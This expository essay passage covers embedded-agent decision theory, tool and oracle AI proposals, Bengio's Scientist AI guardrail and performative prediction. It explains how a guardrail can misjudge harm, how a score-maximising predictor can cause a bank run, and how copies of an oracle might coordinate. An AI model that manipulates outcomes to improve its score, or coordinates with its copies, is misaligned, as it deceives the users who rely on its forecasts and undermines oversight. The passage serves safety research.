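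An agent that thinks of itself as outside its environment can behave the same way if it believes that its move causes the other player to copy it. That belief is false, but the agent will never see evidence against it. The agents in this example treat their own move only as evidence of what the other player will do.

Treating actions as interventions, as Ortega and colleagues recommend, would make each twin defect, because it would infer nothing about the other's choice from its own. In the frog example, the program applied a link that held for an expert who knew where the prize was, but the program did not know. The twins, however, run the same program, so each one's choice is evidence about the other's. An agent that conditions on its actions is safe only if its hypotheses correctly describe how it chooses them.

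### Equilibria between such agents

In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution in game theory, no player can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, with its actions counted as evidence. Those beliefs must also give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens.

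Suppose each twin gives probability 0.99 to both cooperating and 0.01 to both defecting. If a twin defects, it expects the other to defect too, so each prefers to cooperate. As the 0.01 shrinks towards zero, each still prefers to cooperate and the prediction of mutual cooperation becomes exact, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe. They build sets of hypotheses that meet this condition using either reflective oracles or an alternative construction of their own. The agents then learn to predict one another correctly, including how each predicts the others.

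Correct prediction is useful, but the equilibrium guarantees little outside these simple games. When agents must also learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, because agents with dogmatic priors never test their beliefs about the actions they avoid.

They also define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which all the agents use the same rule to judge what would follow from actions that nobody takes. In repeated games, the agents approach this equilibrium if they all start with the same mixture. Sharing a starting mixture is a reasonable assumption for copies of one program, but much less so for agents with different designers.

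### The costs, and agents built on foundation models

No real agent can do the calculations that these results assume. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, partly because it has been shown to be easier to approximate on a computer than AIXI has. But they call its reliance on unlimited computation a serious limitation, and say it isn't clear how such an agent would handle self-improvement. An agent with limited computing power also couldn't work through the reasoning of another agent as complex as itself, so the guarantee of consistent mutual prediction wouldn't apply to it.

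The other drawback is that the agents cooperate in a case where they should defect according to causal decision theory. This is the dispute over Newcomb's problem, with a copy in place of the predictor. The theorems about equilibria don't settle it because they assume an evidential definition of best response.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for that definition. It allows cooperation that causal agents can't reach, and it fits present-day foundation models, the large predictive models on which many AI agents are built. These models estimate conditional probabilities over sequences that mix actions and observations, and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason is about convenience, and it has a drawback, because conditioning on their own outputs exposes such models to the delusions that Ortega and colleagues described. They argue that a model can learn to treat its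 own actions as interventions if its training uses counterfactual error signals, which roughly means correcting it by what the expert would have done in its place.

According to Meulemans and colleagues, developers usually treat a pretrained predictor only as a starting point for the agent's policy, then improve that policy by reinforcing behavior that earned reward in the past. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent surrounded by other learning agents should instead use its predictor to anticipate how those agents will change. They also point out that several AI agents may be instances of the same base model, which would give each a reason to expect the others to behave as it does. The strength of that reason depends on how similarly the instances behave when their instructions and information differ, which can't be inferred from the theory of exact twins.

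## Predictors built without goals

The developers of a foundation model could also build a predictor without turning it into an agent. If prediction is a separable part of an agent, it should be possible to build only that part and leave the decisions to people. People propose this mostly because they think a machine that only answers questions would be safer than one that acts.

### Forecasting first

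Tim Tyler, who argued with Curt Welch about how much an agent has to predict, expected developers to build general forecasters before general agents, because forecasters are easier to build. He compared the role of inductive inference in machine intelligence to that of lift in flight, which is central but not all an aircraft needs. He described Dewey's paper on value learning, which kept AIXI's predictor and changed only the evaluation, as closely related to his "forecasting first" ideas.

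A forecaster is easier to build partly because its designers can measure its progress without deciding what it is for. If a predictor gives probability p to the next item in a record, a code based on its predictions can store that item in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make a smaller file. Suppose rain follows 70% of the farmer's cloudy evenings. The code uses an average of 0.88 bits per evening if the predictor always gives rain a probability of 0.7, and 1 bit if it always gives 0.5. Training a language model to predict text reduces the same average number of bits per item.

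Tyler was roughly right about the order of events, since language models could predict text well some years before anyone built useful agents out of them. But his argument was about what is easier to build, and it doesn't imply that a system built to forecast will only ever forecast.

### Tool AI

The best-known version of the proposal came from Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and objected, among other things, that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent, in his description, calculates which action would maximise some quantity P and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the result, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives.

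Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* records him saying that it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise, though he granted that one could fit a utility function to it. This concession does little to weaken his point, because describing a route planner as an expected-utility maximiser doesn't make it act on the routes it plans.

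Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software, including chess programs, was a tool in this sense. A chess program can play the move it finds, or it can show the five best moves with their scores to someone studying the position. It searches and evaluates moves the same way in both cases. So a tool in his sense evaluates outcomes as well as predicting them, and lacks only the last step of an expected-utility agent, which is taking the action it rates highest.

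In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, claimed that a faulty tool would go wrong in much the same way as a faulty agent. He argued that if Hutter built AIXI as a tool, it would find the same plan that AIXI would carry out as an agent, and a person who followed the plan would get the same result. Some readers had attributed to the institute the view that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and one suggested that the institute try to prove this as a theorem. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't believe it, at least not in that form.

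The display helps only if the user can spot the flaw. A user can do this with a driving route because the map shows nearly everything that matters about the trip. A plan for curing a disease or running an economy has an enormous number of consequences, so the tool has to leave most of them out of its summary. To choose which ones to include, it needs some account of what the user cares about. Karnofsky's design therefore still faces the problem of evaluation, although an incomplete summary is easier to recover from than an action already taken, because the user can still ask another question.

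### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a more restricted design called *Scientist AI*. It is meant to explain the world rather than act in it, and it has two parts.

The *world model* takes in observations and produces theories that might explain them, with a probability for each. The *inference machine* takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and uses those theories to estimate the probability of Y given X. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. If T stands for a theory and D for the data, its ideal answer is

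P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

with the sum running over the theories. This is the same averaging that the farmer did with her two hypotheses about rain, and Solomonoff did with every computable one.

The design also separates what is true from what people say. An ordinary language model predicts text, so if most writers on a subject are wrong, it learns to repeat their errors. If an official's website said "the dam is safe", the Scientist AI would treat this as evidence that the official wrote those words, and would look for the best explanation of why. The dam might be safe, or the official might have wanted to avoid a panic.

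Bengio and colleagues think a predictor built without goals could speed up scientific research, help people build more advanced AI safely, and act as a guardrail for agents. A guardrail estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
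|---|---|---|---|
| The action is routine | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It has a known side effect | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| It disables a safety system | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.008 |

The total is 0.0098. If the operators have set the limit at 0.005, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on its most probable theory would have estimated the chance of harm at 0.001 and allowed the action.

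The system is meant to be safe because it has no goals for the world to satisfy and can act only by giving probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that goals might still emerge during training, or that the answers might influence the world in subtler ways. To reduce these risks, it suggests training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, and asking it only counterfactual questions. Bengio and colleagues also expect extra computing power to make the system safer, because it would bring the answers closer to the correct Bayesian probabilities.

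This last approach is attractive, but it depends on the prior and on the training. Bayesian probabilities are correct only relative to a prior, and a guardrail has to evaluate actions that nobody has taken yet, for which there is the least evidence to correct a bad prior. A real neural network also only approximates the formula. If the network gives the third theory a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the difference goes to the routine theory, the estimate of harm falls to about 0.0026 and the guardrail allows the action.

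In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the Scientist AI. At the start of 2026 the Scientist AI was still a research programme, with no finished system to compare with the leading agents.

### From answers to actions

Any good predictor can be the main part of an agent. Suppose a predictor answers questions of the form "if I do a, how likely is X?" A short program can then

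1. ask this question about every action on a list,
2. pick the action with the highest answer, and
3. carry it out.

Suppose a program asks a predictor how likely X is after each available action, then takes the action with the highest probability. Together, the program and the predictor form an expected-utility agent whose utility is 1 if X happens and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor itself is unchanged and still doesn't have X as a goal. A person could replace the program by asking the same questions and choosing the same way, but would be slower.

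The distinction between a predictor and an agent still matters, even though a predictor is useful only if people act on its answers. The answer "0.3" to a question about rain was selected for accuracy, whereas a search through a billion candidate plans selects one for its predicted effect on some outcome X. That plan is exposed to the optimiser's curse, and it may bring about X in a way nobody would have agreed to. A farmer who asks about three options of her own runs little of this risk, but the risk grows as she hands over more of the search.

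Users have reasons to let a predictor act on its own answers. A systems administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that he writes a program to answer a question, and once it has answered reliably for a while, he lets it act on its answers with as little human input as possible. He called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression". He needed long experience and many errors to learn how to do this safely, and the resulting programs still surprised him.

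The essayist Gwern Branwen made the general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Part of the argument is economic, since a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and can't compete at all in a business such as high-speed trading. Branwen also argues that agents should be better at prediction, because they can choose what to observe, compute and learn from.

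A predictor that chooses its observations can need far fewer of them. Suppose a row of 1,024 lamps is dark up to some point and lit from there on, and a predictor has to find that point. If it sees lamps at random, it takes about 1,500 observations on average to see both of the lamps next to the change. If it can choose which lamp to look at, it can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes ten observations.

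The economic argument has held up well. Companies now turn language models into agents and sell them, a step Gwern said users would want. The argument about learning is also sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "tools become agents". A program that chooses which lamp to look at is choosing actions. It has something like a goal, which is to learn where the change is, but it doesn't need preferences about anything else. Designers can limit it to harmless observations, though this restricts what it can learn. Russell and Wefald's programs, which chose their own computations, were agents in the same restricted sense.

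Users also sometimes do better by keeping a human to check plans. Suppose an automated plan is worth 10 if it is sound, but one plan in a hundred is faulty and causes a loss of 2,000. Acting without a check is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1. If a check costs 3 and catches four faulty plans out of five, acting after a check is worth 9.9 − 0.002 × 2,000 − 3 = 2.9, so the user should keep the human. If a faulty plan causes a loss of only 100, the figures are 8.9 without the check and 6.7 with it, so the user should drop the check. But users will count only their own losses, so if a faulty plan causes a loss of 100 to its user and 1,900 to everyone else, the user will drop a check that everyone else would want.

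The case for leaving out the last step therefore seems to depend on a rule that binds everyone, and a commenter on Karnofsky's post doubted that any such rule could last. He imagined a time when a student with $200 of computing power could build a dangerous agent in a week, and asked whether anyone would be comfortable relying on a gentleman's agreement not to. This objection weakens the guardrail less than the other parts of Bengio's proposal, because a guardrail is useful even when many agents already exist. However, the people who run those agents must still be willing, or obliged, to install it.

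### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even if nobody builds the extra step, people read forecasts and react to them. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a financially sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's probability q that there will be a run on a bank this week. If q is below 0.5, most customers stay calm, and the true chance of a run is 0.1. If q is 0.5 or more, enough of them hurry to withdraw their money that the true chance is 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore both be exactly right, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

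Designers commonly score such forecasts by squared error, which is (q − 1)² if the run happens and q² if it doesn't. If f(q) is the true chance of a run once q has appeared in the newspaper, the expected squared error is

(q − f(q))² + f(q) × (1 − f(q))

The left-hand term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The right-hand term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the true chance is 1/2. A weather forecaster can improve her expected score only by bringing her forecast closer to the true chance, but a forecaster whose readers react to the forecast can also improve it by making the event more predictable.

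For forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, the left-hand term is zero and the right-hand term is 0.09, so both score equally well. Now suppose a frightening forecast makes the true chance 0.95 instead of 0.9.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

A predictor that chooses its forecast to maximize its expected score will publish a 0.95 probability of a bank run and cause the run, even though it has no goal concerning banks. The forecast is accurate, and its expected score is higher because a 95% chance of a run leaves less uncertainty about the outcome than a 10% chance does.

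A predictor of this kind may not be accurate. Suppose the customers react smoothly, so that after a forecast of q the chance of a run is f(q) = 0.4 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 0.8 matches the resulting chance, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. But the expected squared error is 0.4 − 0.3q, which is 0.16 at q = 0.8 and 0.1 at q = 1. The predictor therefore scores best by forecasting a run with certainty, although the true chance after that forecast is 0.9. Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues proved in 2023 that when a forecast influences the event, the forecast with the best expected score usually isn't the one the forecaster would believe after publishing it. For yes-or-no events, they showed that scoring rules can make the gap between these two forecasts as small as one likes, provided the influence is limited. They also showed that this is impossible with three or more possible outcomes.

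### Retraining and steering

*Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the subject its usual mathematical form. In one of its motivating cases, a lender charges more interest to customers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. In the paper, a predictor is *performatively stable* if it is the most accurate one for the data that appear after people have reacted to it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other predictor would have a lower error after people had reacted to that other predictor instead.

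With the smooth reaction, 0.8 is stable and 1 is optimal. A designer can reach the stable forecast by publishing a forecast, recording how often runs follow at many similar banks, setting the next forecast to that frequency, and repeating. Starting from 0, the forecasts go to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and settle at 0.8. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining settles on a single stable predictor if the error function is well behaved and people don't react too strongly. For squared error, this roughly means that a change in the forecast must produce a smaller change in the outcome.

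They also proved that stable and optimal predictors are close together when the reaction is weak. If f(q) is 0.4 + 0.1q, the stable forecast is 0.444 and the optimal one is 0.4375, so it would hardly matter which one the newspaper printed. The bank with the sudden panic at 0.5 doesn't meet this condition, because a tiny change in q can move the true chance from 0.1 to 0.95. Retraining then ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.5, and at 0.95 otherwise.

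A predictor can cause a bank run in two different ways. If its designer retrains it on the results, its prediction may reach 0.95 because she happened to start at 0.6, and starting at 0.3 would have avoided this. A predictor that selects its outputs for their effect on its score will reach 0.95 from any starting point.

Which of them a designer gets depends on how the training assigns credit. Ordinary training adjusts the forecast after the event, as if the event had been going to happen anyway. Its adjustments follow only the first term of the true slope of the expected error,

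2(q − f(q)) + f′(q) × (1 − 2q)

where f′(q) is how fast the true chance rises with the forecast. The second term is the benefit of changing the world. At q = 0.8 in the smooth example, the first term is zero and ordinary training stops there. The second is 0.5 × (1 − 1.6) = −0.3, which means that a higher forecast would still reduce the error. A method that tries out forecasts and reinforces whatever scored well, as reinforcement learning does, will pick up this second term too.

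In Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, people at a company argue over whether its general-purpose predictor will learn to manipulate the customers. The story includes the reassuring argument that training only corrects errors after the fact, but it also compares the inside of a predictor to a prediction market, in which many small parts bet on what will happen and the successful ones gain influence. A trader can profit by making a bet come true. In the bank example, suppose the market's forecast is 0.4 and a part of the predictor buys enough shares to push it to 0.6, paying about 0.5 for each. The newspaper prints 0.6, the customers panic, and each share is now worth 0.95 on average. The part gains 0.45 per share and has more influence over the next forecast.

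Designers can also introduce the preference from outside without noticing. Suppose a company trains a hundred predictors in the ordinary way and tries each in a different town, where half settle at 0.1 and half at 0.95. If the company keeps the ones with the lowest error, it will mostly keep those that cause bank runs, although none of them selected its outputs for that purpose.

It's hard to say how serious this is for present systems. A language model first learns from text that has already been written, so its predictions can't affect what it is scored on, except to the extent that newer collections include text by earlier models. Developers then usually train it further on how much people like its answers or how well it completes tasks, which does reward it for the effects of its outputs. For a developer who wants a pure predictor, this later stage is a greater risk than the original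 training.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

The most direct remedy is to score a predictor only on forecasts that couldn't have influenced anything. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke worked this out in 2017 for what they called a counterfactual oracle (an oracle is a system that only answers questions). Before anyone sees an answer, a random device decides whether to seal it. Nobody reads a sealed answer, and the system is scored on it once the outcome is known. The system gets no score for answers that people read.

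Suppose the device seals 1% of the bank forecasts, and the chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing is 0.15. The predictor does best by forecasting 0.15, however customers would react to reading it. If the newspaper prints that forecast, customers stay calm and the true chance falls to 0.1. The printed forecast is then off by 0.05, but the predictor had no incentive to influence the customers.

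This seems to me the best of the remedies, but the designers have to learn the outcomes of the sealed cases, and they need many questions. With 1% of answers sealed, it takes about 10,000 questions to get 100 scores. The method resembles the decision market that sometimes requires hiring the less promising developer, and it has the same drawback, since no one can act on a sealed warning. It suits weekly forecasts about banks much better than a single question about whether some new technology will cause a disaster.

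The answer also describes a world in which nobody reads it. If the bank would respond to a published warning by borrowing enough cash to survive, the forecast does not account for that borrowing. People who want to know what will happen once they have read the forecast need to ask a different question, which again has two consistent answers.

The method also assumes that the predictor's only goal is to score well on the current question. Readers of Karnofsky's post had already argued about this in 2012. One worried that a powerful oracle would issue self-fulfilling prophecies and steer people towards easier questions later. Another replied that an oracle with no goal beyond the current question has no incentive to influence the next one. A third answered that many copies of the oracle might still coordinate, with each making the others' forecasts come true. Sealing one copy's answer doesn't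 prevent this if people read the other copies' answers, so the designers would have to seal all the answers together.

A simpler precaution is to train the predictor only on forecasts that nobody sees until the outcome is known, and to stop training before anyone uses it, so that it is never scored on a published forecast. Bengio and colleagues' fixed training objective has a similar purpose. The precaution works only if the predictor behaves the same way when people do read its forecasts. That is likely if it learned simply to be accurate. But training on unread forecasts can't show what it would do if it had instead learned to reduce its error by any means available, because the two kinds of predictor behave identically until their forecasts have an effect.

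Armstrong and O'Rorke also considered limiting the oracle to a short list of answers written in advance by people. With a list of 1,000, an answer conveys at most ten bits, which leaves little room for elaborate manipulation. An answer could still cause a bank run, though, since the list could include both "0.1" and "0.95".

For the bank, the predictor could instead report how the chance of a run depends on the printed forecast. If that forecast is below 0.5, the chance is 0.1, and otherwise it is 0.95. The designers can check only the part of this report that concerns the forecast they print, just as a manager sees only the results of the developer she hires. But the report shows that 0.1 and 0.95 are both consistent forecasts, so a person can choose between them. The choice is easy for a bank run. For a published forecast of an election or of house prices, each consistent forecast may favour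 different people, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another.
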